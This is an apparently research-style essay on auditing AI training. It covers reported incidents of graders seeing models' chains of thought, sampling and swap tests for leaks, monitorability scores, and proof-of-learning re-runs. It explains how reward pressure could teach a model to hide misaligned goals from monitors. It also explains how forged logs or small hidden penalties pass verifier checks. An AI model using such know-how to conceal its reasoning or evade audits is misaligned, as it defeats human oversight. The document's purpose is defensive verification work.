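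In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) use proofs to tie each reward to the request and grader that produced it. They found that an ordinary proof of a grader's computation stayed valid after they substituted details such as which request it belonged to. Their own proofs cover the request, the grader's weights and its numerical configuration, and verification failed for every substitution they tried. For graders with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce. Even at 50 seconds each, proving a million rewards one after another would take about 19 months, so a developer would probably have to prove only a sample.

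Such a proof shows which model computed the score, but not how the developer trained it. Whether the model counts as a probe under the wording of the claim depends on that training, so the grader needs its own training record.

The developer should save the grader's code, container and weights with that record, and log every service the grader called. A verifier can then rerun the grader offline on the saved input. Any probe built into the grader will be in the saved code. If the grader called a probe running elsewhere, the offline run will either fail or return a different score from the one in the log, such as 0.9 instead of 0.7.

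## Auditing what the graders could see

In the best-documented cases of unwanted information reaching a reward, graders at Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally had access to the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. A chain of thought is text rather than a reading of activations, but in both cases an auditor has to check the records for information that reached the reward when it shouldn't have.

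Activations and chains of thought are also sensitive for a similar reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that both can contain things that training penalizes a model for showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor can use these signs only as long as the reward doesn't also penalize them in the activations or chain of thought.

### The incidents

The error that exposed chains of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes occurred in only three groups of environments. (An episode is one attempt at a task, and an environment is a task together with the code that runs and scores it.) According to Anthropic, these groups covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a few science and maths environments. In some of them, a preference model, a network that predicts which answers people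 would prefer, received the reasoning. Nobody can tell from such a model's code whether it rewards a certain style of reasoning. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A separate, earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's *System Card* (2026). Redwood Research says the error occurred in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

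In an older case, graders could also see Claude Opus 4's chains of thought, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it, and credits Anthropic and the evaluation organization METR with clearing up the confusion. The account is in Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). The code may have done what its programmers intended, in which case an auditor looking for malfunctions would have found none. This is another reason to write down the claim before checking it.

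Zvi quotes new estimates from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for the share of episodes that had leaked reasoning and that Anthropic then trained on: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. He describes them as lower bounds. The 5.1% doesn't necessarily correct the earlier 8%, which may have included episodes that Anthropic never trained on. Anthropic also admitted that it found more leaks after it had thought almost all of them were closed.

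OpenAI found its own case with a system it had built to automatically detect training on chains of thought. A scan of past runs showed that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI published its findings as *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after Redwood Research had commented on a draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood Research couldn't tell whether this meant 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or of one portion, and cautiously assumed the former.

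Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's errors happened because many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check for new environments. It proposes looking for such errors by reading random grader inputs and by altering the chain of thought to see whether the reward changes.

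### Reading random grader inputs

In the first procedure, an auditor picks episodes at random and checks whether the exact input the grader received for each contains a chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks 100 inputs would probably have been enough to catch the 8% error.

Suppose a fraction f of all episodes is affected. One random draw misses the error with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one affected episode is therefore

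P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 8%, the probability that ten draws all miss is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. It is still 5.4% after 35 draws and falls just below 5% after 36, so an auditor who wants a 95% chance of detection needs 36 inputs. In general, the number of inputs needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), rounded up. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, 3 / f is a good estimate when f is small. With f = 3.8%, the auditor needs 78 inputs.

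| Share of episodes affected | Case with that share | Inputs needed for 95% detection | Chance that 100 inputs reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April figure | 36 | Over 99.9% |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August figure | 58 | 99.5% |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 110 | 94% |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 199 | 78% |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August figure | 1,497 | 18% |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 29,956 | 1% |

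The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every affected input. Redwood Research adds the condition that someone has clearly told the auditor to look for exposed reasoning, since a person checking whether the rewards are sensible could easily miss it. If the auditor misses half of the affected inputs, an 8% error is as hard to find as a 4% one, and the auditor has to check 74 inputs instead of 36.

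By the same formula, if 100 random inputs are all clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of inputs containing a chain of thought is below 3%. More clean inputs lower this limit, but it never reaches zero, so a sample can't establish that no grader ever saw a chain of thought. The investor site Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take 2,995 clean inputs.

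A program can search all 30,000 grader inputs, which are too many for a person to read carefully. If the developer has saved both the outputs and the grader inputs, the program can check whether passages from each episode's chain of thought appear in the corresponding input. This search would miss reasoning that another program had summarized or translated before it reached the grader, so it makes sense for a person to read some inputs as well.

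An auditor can also read a few inputs from each environment instead of sampling evenly from the whole run. All episodes in an environment usually share the same scoring code, so an error tends to affect either most of them or none, and a few inputs would catch it even in a rarely used environment. Reviewing every environment seems feasible, since Anthropic has done something like it for other faults. In April 2026 it stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them all, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report. More than 10% of the environments in use had problems, such as broken tasks, wrong settings or openings for reward hacking.

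Redwood Research suggests looking more closely at the most influential parts of training, such as the end. This can greatly reduce the number of episodes to check. Suppose an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, all within the last 1% of training. The error then affects 1% of the episodes in that part, so a random sample of 299 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode. Sampling from the whole run would take 29,956 episodes to reach the same chance.

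Timing is a harder problem, because there may be no representative sample of environments to draw from before the first production run. Redwood Research notes that the audit could at least have found the error before the next models were trained, which might have kept the error out of Mythos Preview's training.

An outside verifier should choose the inputs itself and rerun the grader on some of them. Otherwise the developer could hand over clean inputs that the grader never received.

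### Changing only the chain of thought

The second procedure, a swap test, checks whether the chain of thought affects the reward. The auditor takes a finished episode and replaces the chain of thought, leaving the prompt, actions and answer unchanged, then runs the complete scoring program on both versions. If the program doesn't have access to the chain of thought, the reward should stay the same.

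If the grader is a program that only runs unit tests, any difference in score reveals a leak. A language model used as a grader can give the same input different scores, so the auditor first has to score the original several times to measure that variation. Suppose the original gets 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7 out of 10, and the version with new reasoning gets 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5. The averages are 7.2 and 4.4, and the difference between them is much larger than the variation within either group. Redwood Research expects software could spot such differences automatically, so the test could run on a large scale.

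Small effects are much harder to find. In its review of OpenAI's case, Redwood Research imagines a grader whose score is usually unaffected by the chain of thought but shifts by one point on a ten-point scale 1% of the time. If the shifts all go in the same direction, the average moves by 0.01 points. Suppose repeated scores of the same input have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the auditor would need about 20,000 pairs for a shift of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. Shifts in both directions could cancel out, in which case the auditor would have to look at the spread of the scores rather than the average.

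The auditor should choose replacement text that the grader would probably react to, such as an admission that the model never ran the tests it claims to have passed, or a statement that it wants more power. A neutral paraphrase is less useful because even a grader that reads every word may give it the same score as the original. Models may write such admissions or statements very rarely, so an auditor who only compares ordinary episodes might never find one. Inserting them shows how the grader would have treated them, but not how often they came up in training.

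Reading a grader's inputs and swapping the text can give different answers. If a grader received the chain of thought but ignored it, an auditor reading the inputs will find the exposure, but swapping the text will not change the reward. It would then be false to claim that graders "did not see" the reasoning, even though the reasoning might not have affected the reward.

### How OpenAI measured the effect

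OpenAI already knew that an exposure had occurred and wanted to find out whether it had done any damage. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had two main lines of evidence.

OpenAI first compared the scores of graders that could see the chain of thought with those of graders that couldn't. To judge how much disagreement was normal, it also compared two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as those two did.

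This rules out a large effect on the scores. But Redwood Research notes that two graders without access to the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time just because of their prompts, which would hide an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the chain of thought. It would have preferred the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. That would indicate how much of the reward came from reading the chain of thought.

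The second line of evidence was the trained model's monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of the model's behaviour. The usual score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is the monitor's sensitivity times its specificity:

g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor passes)

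A monitor that flags 80% of deceptive answers and passes 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the deception but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

To use this score, a tester needs to know which answers have the property, and one way to know is to cause it deliberately. For example, the tester could give the model the same question with and without a hint, then ask the monitor to tell from the reasoning whether the hint affected the answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's method to another model, using 30 sampled responses for each version of a prompt. It uses one set of responses to find the prompts on which the change had a real effect, and another to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have favoured prompts on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

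*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released OpenAI's code for the score and most of its test data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the measurement on any model whose full chain of thought they can access. For a commercial model, that access may require the developer's cooperation.

OpenAI found that the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. But something else in the same stage might have made the model easier to monitor and so masked the damage. Rerunning the training without the fault addresses this problem, since the rest of the training stays the same. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

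Anthropic seems to have reached a less comforting conclusion about its own model. In April it said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one encouraging result, the model solved maths problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning text. This suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its choice of words, but a model can also leave things out. By August, according to Zvi, Anthropic believed that the leaks had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. It based this on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

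The cause is hard to isolate in Anthropic's case. Before the August report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading was not the main reason. He thinks Claude models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so rewarding good answers probably changes how they reason too.

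### An effect too rare to show up

Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Much of the remaining concern is about effects that would be important but too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

Redwood Research gives an example. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model mentions in its chain of thought that it wants power for misaligned ends. The grader gives these episodes a lower reward and treats all others normally. Over the course of training, the model learns to stop mentioning such goals, though it may still have them. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, this would involve 0.1% of 1.5% of episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right for 1%.)

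Comparing the graders would be unlikely to reveal this, because they would disagree on only one affected episode in a thousand. The monitorability score could easily miss it too. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses has about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 30. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also excluded interventions that changed the model's output less than 5% of the time, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but biases the score towards common behaviours.

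Even fifteen in a million can be a lot of training, because frontier companies do reinforcement learning at a very large scale. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the chain of thought affected the reward in 1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure. Redwood Research suspects that this is more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. In making this estimate, it assumes that a weak influence on many episodes has the same effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. It knows of no strong evidence against this, but thinks the companies' own researchers probably know much more about it.

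OpenAI had tried to answer this concern with experiments that deliberately applied such pressure. All but one applied it to more samples than the accidental grading had affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But other properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated for rare statements about misaligned goals.

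It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had taught these models to keep quiet about such things. It also estimated that, even then, their reasoning would usually reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The larger problem would be that researchers had missed evidence of misalignment, and that later models trained on these models' outputs might have learned to keep quiet too.

Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's case at three levels of trust in the company. If OpenAI's undisclosed information supports its conclusions, the case looks very reasonable. If the reader counts only the published evidence, the case is somewhat weaker, because OpenAI sometimes says something is fine without showing why. If the reader suspects OpenAI of publishing only what helps its case, the evidence is not convincing at all. OpenAI answered Redwood Research's most important questions by adding to the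 post, but did not publish the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. A verifier that can't assume good faith would need to know that scale and have access to the graders to run its own swap tests.

Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidents like these. Training on earlier models' outputs, or rewarding answers in a way that also affects the reasoning, could easily have damaged monitorability more than such a small amount of accidental grading. So even a perfect audit of the graders' inputs would not show that a chain of thought is reliable.

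### Swapping a probe score

An auditor can adapt the swap test to interpretability signals by keeping the text fixed and changing the probe's score. Changing the text instead would change the activations and so the probe's score, but it might also change an ordinary grader's score, and the auditor couldn't separate the two effects.

In the earlier example, the reward of 0.7 was 0.9 from unit tests minus a penalty of 0.2 for a probe score. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 times the probe score, which was 0.5. The auditor reruns the scoring program on the same episode with the probe score overwritten. The reward rises to 0.9 when the score is set to 0 and falls to 0.5 when it is set to 1. If the program did not use the probe score, all three rewards would be the same.

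The auditor should try very high and very low scores, because many penalties apply only above a threshold. If this program penalized only scores above 0.8, changing a score from 0.5 to 0 would have no effect, while changing it to 1 would lower the reward.

This works for a probe the auditor knows about, such as one the developer uses for monitoring and says it keeps out of training. Undeclared probes are harder to detect. An auditor reading a grader's input will recognize a chain of thought at once, but a probe score may be an unlabelled number, or may not appear in the input at all because the scoring program computes it.

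If the undeclared probe reads the model in training, the scoring program needs access to that model's activations. The auditor can test for this by running the program on the same text with a different checkpoint attached. If the reward includes a probe score, it will probably change, provided the two checkpoints are far enough apart for their activations to differ noticeably. A reward that depends only on the text will vary no more than the grader normally does.

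A probe on a frozen copy would pass this test, because its score doesn't depend on which checkpoint is attached. To look for one, the auditor can replace the replies from each service that the scoring program calls, one service at a time, and see which replacements change the reward. Some of the services that affect the reward will be legitimate, such as a program that runs unit tests, so the auditor still has to find out what each one computes.

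The sampling formula applies here too. If a probe contributed to the reward in 1.5% of episodes, the auditor would have to test 199 random episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one such episode, and more if some swaps failed to show an effect. Testing each version of the scoring program in each environment would again be more efficient.

The same approach works for filters and preference labels. The auditor can change the probe's score and see whether the filter still keeps the example, or whether the labelling program still ranks the same answer higher. The approach doesn't work for decisions people make, since an auditor can't rerun an engineer's choice of checkpoint with a different audit result.

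The audit also has to change for the gradient route, where the probe's score doesn't affect the reward. The auditor has to look at the weight update instead, which means repeating a training step.

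## Re-running logged training steps

A verifier can look for the gradient route by repeating some of the logged steps with the declared loss and comparing the resulting weights with the saved ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a procedure designed for ownership disputes, so some parts of it suit the claim about interpretability signals better than others.

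### The procedure

The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps. For every step, it also logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate η (the step size). The verifier then checks the log:

1. It checks the initial weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier tests statistically whether each layer's weights fit the declared distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.
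2. It computes the distance between each checkpoint and the next, for example by adding up the squared differences between the weights and taking the square root.
3. In each epoch, it picks the Q pairs of neighbouring checkpoints that are furthest apart.
4. For each pair, it compares the examples with their hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps.
5. It measures the distance between its own result and the later checkpoint. If this is at most a tolerance δ for every pair, it accepts the log.

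Suppose the toy model from the first section was trained on the same batch twice, and the log records w = 1 at the start and w = 1.9 two steps later. The verifier starts at 1 and computes 1.6 and then 1.9, so the distance from the logged value is 0. If the log had recorded 2.1 instead, the distance would be 0.2, and a verifier with δ = 0.01 would reject the log.

The test of the initial weights is strict. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier failed it after about seven training steps and a larger one after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

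The verifier checks the largest updates because a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump between them. In an experiment with 200 epochs, this jump was much larger than any genuine update, so checking the largest update in each epoch would have found it. A check of 200 random steps would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of including the jump.

A small probe penalty causes no such jump because it changes many updates slightly. A verifier checking for such a penalty should therefore also re-run random stretches of training, using the sampling formula from the previous section to decide how many.

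### Setting the tolerance

The verifier can't demand identical weights, because the same program can give slightly different results on the same data. A graphics processor adds many numbers in an order that can vary, and it rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

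These differences grow during training because each step starts from weights that already differ slightly from those in the original run. Jia and colleagues re-ran the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and measured the error as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.1% for single steps but 95.5% for the whole training, even with the same starting weights and batches.

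The tolerance δ must therefore be larger than the error of an honest re-run, or the verifier will reject honest developers. It must also be far smaller than the distance between independent runs, or the verifier might accept a checkpoint from a different run. For ResNet-20, independent runs ended 71.4 apart and single-step re-runs were off by about 0.07, so the range of workable tolerances is wide. The range is narrower when the verifier re-runs longer stretches of training.

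The verifier has to calibrate δ in advance for the model, hardware, settings and checkpoint interval. It should also allow for the number of comparisons. If each honest stretch has a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that 1,000 stretches all pass is only 37%, so a single failure is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove cheating.

One of Jia and colleagues' rules of thumb sets δ to the average size of a few ordinary updates. That is strict enough to tell unrelated runs apart, but it can miss a hidden penalty. Over k = 10 steps, a penalty that made up 5% of each update would move the weights by at most about half an update, so it would pass.

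### What the check costs

Jia and colleagues' training runs each had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. A verifier who checks the largest single step in each epoch repeats 200 steps, or about 0.3% of a run. With Q = 5 and k = 10, the verifier repeats 10,000 steps, or 13%.

The developer can save storage by keeping fewer checkpoints, but the verifier then has to repeat longer stretches of training. Jia and colleagues describe one checkpoint per epoch as common practice and found that, at that interval, re-run errors were still well below the distance between independent runs. But checking even one stretch per epoch then means repeating the entire training.

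For a large model, storage may be the harder limit. A run of 100,000 steps with k = 100 produces 1,000 checkpoints, which take up 2 petabytes at 2 terabytes each. Saving the weights at half precision (16 bits instead of 32) halves this. Jia and colleagues report that the lower precision adds very little error, though their tolerance was much looser than a search for a hidden penalty requires.

The verifier also has to see the data for the steps it repeats. By Jia and colleagues' formula, checking one step in each of the 200 epochs would reveal about 40% of the training examples, because the batches differ from epoch to epoch. If training uses each example only once, the share of examples revealed equals the share of steps repeated.

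### What a match says about a hidden penalty

A re-run can reveal a hidden penalty only if the program the verifier runs doesn't contain it. If the developer supplies a compiled program that secretly adds a probe penalty to the loss, the re-run will add it too, and the weights will match. The verifier therefore has to read the source code and build the program from it.

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider it too much work for a verifier to reimplement training programs from a description, and instead assume that the verifier receives an executable program whose inner workings are hard to inspect. That may be realistic for ownership disputes, but re-running such a program would not help detect a hidden penalty.

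Even with a clean program, a re-run can't detect a probe that affected the reward, the preference labels or the choice of data, because the verifier takes all of these from the log. It can detect a penalty in the loss, steering, ablation or an edited gradient, since these change a step's result even when its inputs are the same.

Suppose the declared loss is R, but the developer actually trained with R + λω, where ω is the probe penalty. In plain gradient descent, the penalty contributes an extra push of ηλ∇ω at each step. If G is an upper limit on the size of ∇ω, the penalty shifts the weights over k steps by roughly at most

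shift = η · k · λ · G

If the penalty in the toy model adds 0.05 to the gradient at each step and η = 0.1, the weight is 1.595 instead of 1.6 after one step, and 1.8925 instead of 1.9 after two. The formula gives a shift of 0.1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.01 after two steps, but the actual shift is 0.0075 because the ordinary loss pulls the weight back towards its own minimum. Training can also amplify small differences, as it does with hardware noise, so the formula is only a rough limit.

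For a language model with η = 10⁻⁵, k = 100 and λG = 0.01, the shift is 10⁻⁵, and the verifier will notice it only if δ is smaller. Rounding in half-precision checkpoints alone could make this impossible. It can change a weight of 0.02 by almost 8 × 10⁻⁶, and a hundred such weights would typically be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ from their true values in total.

The effect of such small shifts depends on how sensitive the probe's score is to the weights. Over 100,000 steps, 1,000 shifts of 10⁻⁵ add up to at most 0.01. If G = 1, that lowers the penalty by at most about 0.01, which is negligible if probe scores range from −2.5 to 2.5. But if sensitivity is high, with G = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the same total shift could lower the penalty by 1. A developer could then pass every comparison even though training had noticeably changed the probe's readings.

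A verifier who suspects a particular probe can calculate the direction in which that probe's penalty would push the weights, and measure how far the logged checkpoint differs from the re-run in that direction instead of relying on the total distance. If hardware noise were spread evenly over all directions in a model with a billion weights, noise with a total size of 0.001 would contribute only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in any one direction, so a shift of 10⁻⁵ would be easy to see. Real noise is probably less even, and the verifier would have to measure it in honest re-runs first. This method doesn't help with a probe that the verifier doesn't know about.

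### Adaptive optimizers

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as the others. The formula for the shift doesn't hold for Adam.

Suppose a weight's gradient keeps changing sign and has a typical size of 0.001, and the penalty adds a steady 0.0001. With η = 10⁻⁵, the penalty would shift the weight by 10⁻⁹ per step under plain gradient descent. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so the shift would be about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times as much. But Adam magnifies hardware noise in that gradient by the same factor, so the penalty becomes easier to distinguish from rounding errors in the saved weights but not from noise in the gradients.

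The verifier can also compare the optimizer state, which for Adam includes a running average of recent gradients. The penalty enters this average without being multiplied by the learning rate η, so with λG = 0.01, the average from the re-run could differ from the logged one by up to 0.01, compared with 10⁻⁵ for the weights under plain gradient descent.

The comparison works better over many steps, because the logged average at the start already includes the penalty's earlier effects. With a common setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average, so re-running one step would show only a tenth of the difference, while re-running a hundred would show nearly all of it.

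### Exact re-runs and disputes

If a re-run always gave exactly the same weights, δ could be zero. Any penalty that changed even the last digit of one weight would then be visible, and a penalty too small to do that would have had no effect on the model.

Software libraries offer deterministic modes that remove some of the variation, but Jia and colleagues found that theirs didn't remove enough. When they re-ran the whole training, the deterministic mode reduced the error for ResNet-20 from 95.5% to 56.9% but didn't help with the larger ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

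*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead has the trainer log how it rounded its intermediate results. Rounding removes most small differences between machines, but it can enlarge a difference near a boundary. If one machine calculates 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The auditor therefore reads the trainer's choices from the log and rounds every layer's outputs and the gradients the same way.

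A dishonest developer might try to influence the result through these logged choices. The auditor can limit this by following a logged choice only when the value the auditor computed is close to a boundary.

In this algorithm, the auditor repeats the whole run from the initial weights, which takes about as much computing power as training, or more. The algorithm ends by computing the root of a Merkle tree. Jia and colleagues had decided against Merkle trees because hardware noise would make the hashes differ even for an honest developer. Exact re-runs remove this problem, so equal roots show that all the checkpoints agree.

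If the roots differ, the two sides can find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. They compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If these differ, the first disagreement is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the second half. They repeat this on the half that contains the disagreement, so 1,024 checkpoints take ten comparisons.

Suppose two parties run the same training program, and their results match at checkpoint 611 but differ at checkpoint 612. A third party can settle the dispute by rerunning only the k steps between those checkpoints. This shows who ran the program correctly, but it won't expose a probe penalty included in the agreed program, because both parties would apply the penalty and get matching checkpoints.

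### Forged logs and repairs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They described ways for a forger with the final weights and the training data to produce an acceptable log with less work. The forger makes up intermediate checkpoints and alters the data until a re-run ends within δ of them.

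The seven researchers who proposed the original procedure later examined it more closely with Congyu Fang in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They couldn't get one of these attacks to work, and another worked only with long stretches and a loose tolerance, both of which the verifier can refuse. But they also found two attacks that took much less computation and didn't depend on such favourable settings.

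One attack exploits a fixed δ. If both the logged update and the re-run update are much smaller than δ, the difference between them must be small too, even if no real training took place. Such logs passed when the verifier re-ran every update. The other attack exploits the rule of checking only the largest updates. A forger who knows Q can include Q genuine large updates in each epoch and fake the rest. In tests with Q = 5, the verifier always picked the genuine updates.

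Both attacks are designed for a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding a probe penalty has already paid for the training but can benefit from the same weaknesses. A fixed δ hides any small enough penalty, and a developer who knows that the verifier checks only the largest updates can apply the penalty during the others.

As a repair, Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the tolerance to the size of the update:

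δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the logged update, g′ is the re-run update, and ‖·‖ is the size of an update. With α = 1, this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, because it gives tiny updates a tiny tolerance. It is still far too loose to detect a hidden penalty, since the two updates can point almost 60 degrees apart and pass. To detect a penalty that makes up 1% of each update, the verifier would need an α below about 0.01, and hardware noise would have to be even smaller.

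They also recommended timestamps for the log and commitments to the data. Jia and colleagues had already suggested checking more updates, including some chosen at random.

None of this makes the procedure provably secure. Fang and colleagues proved that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts a required share of honest steps, but it depends on the hardware and software, and nobody knows how to calculate it. There is also a largest tolerance that keeps false acceptances below a given rate. If this largest tolerance is below the smallest one, no δ satisfies both requirements. This happens when a penalty shifts the weights by less than the hardware noise and the verifier measures only the distance.

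Chang and colleagues tried to make the study of forgeries more systematic by classifying them. A forger can fabricate the data or manipulate the training program. One manipulation they studied adds a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards a stolen model, which closely resembles a hidden probe penalty.

Their test measures how much information about the training data can be recovered from the checkpoints. In honest training, the updates depend heavily on the data, while a forger's extra term partly replaces the data's influence. The verifier constructs artificial examples that would produce similar checkpoints, trains new models on them, and measures how accurate those models are on real test data. The verifier doesn't need the original training data, which helps keep it confidential.

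The experiments used small image classifiers. With the largest sets of artificial examples, the honest log gave the highest accuracy for every model and dataset, 7% to 41% higher than the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery often gave higher accuracy than the honest log. The forgery that used the extra loss term was the hardest to detect in almost every case, because training with that term is so similar to honest training.

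A probe penalty would probably be even harder to detect this way than a pull towards a stolen model. The pull has to be strong to shorten the training, but a probe penalty can be weak and leave almost all of the data's influence intact. The test also chooses between competing logs for the same model, and when a developer makes a claim about its own training, there is usually only one log.

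## Testing whether the record fits the weights

A verifier can re-run a logged stretch of training to check whether the logged data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. Even if they do, the developer may have used different data that give nearly the same update, or left a stage of training out of the log in a stretch that the verifier didn't re-run. Other tests compare the record with the checkpoints themselves, and some need little enough compute to apply to every stretch.

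### Different data, same update

Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if either can replace the other in a training log while every update stays within the verifier's tolerance. A developer who wants to remove an example from its log can replace each batch that contained the example by drawing many batches from the remaining data and keeping the one whose update is closest to the original. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, because it already has the true checkpoints.

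They tried this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST dataset. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitutes came within about 10⁻⁶ of the original updates. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

Large batches make forging easier because averages over many examples vary less. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b examples has a variance of σ²/b. Two random batches then give updates within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least

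(1 − σ²/(bε²))²

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 81% for batches of 1,000 and 98% for batches of 10,000.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a model's owner can use a forged training log to dispute membership inference, in which an outsider examines a model and concludes that a particular example was in its training data. The forged log leaves that example out. The researchers produced logs that passed their check for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for outliers, because nothing else in the data had a similar effect on the weights.

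A careful verifier would notice such forgeries more easily when the forger replaces more of each batch. When Suliman and colleagues replaced entire batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the hardware noise at ordinary precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, they were still about 100 times larger. But when they replaced one example in a batch of 100 under bfloat16, some errors were no larger than the noise. A forger who has only a few examples to hide therefore has a much better chance of going unnoticed.

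A tolerance calibrated on the wrong hardware can also cause an honest developer to fail the test. Suliman and colleagues found that a graphics card could reproduce its own LeNet training steps to within about 10⁻⁸, but that results from two types of card could differ by up to 10⁻⁶.

There are also theoretical reasons to think precise forgeries are hard to find. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied the set of data points whose gradient lies within ε of a given gradient. Under certain assumptions, they showed that its volume shrinks at least as fast as

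ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r roughly counts the directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces this limit by a factor of 10,000. They conclude that a forger would need very unusual data, which a verifier could recognize with statistical tests. However, the theory treats data as points in a continuous space, which suits images better than text.

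A matching update is stronger evidence for the logged data if the developer couldn't choose them to fit the weights.

### Fixing the seed in advance

Choi and colleagues restrict that choice with a random seed that depends on the whole dataset. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

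H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ joins items end to end, and s_rand is the developer's number, which lets the developer train on the same data with different seeds. Public random generators turn s into the initial weights and the order of the training data. The last examples in this order form a validation set, which the developer leaves out of training.

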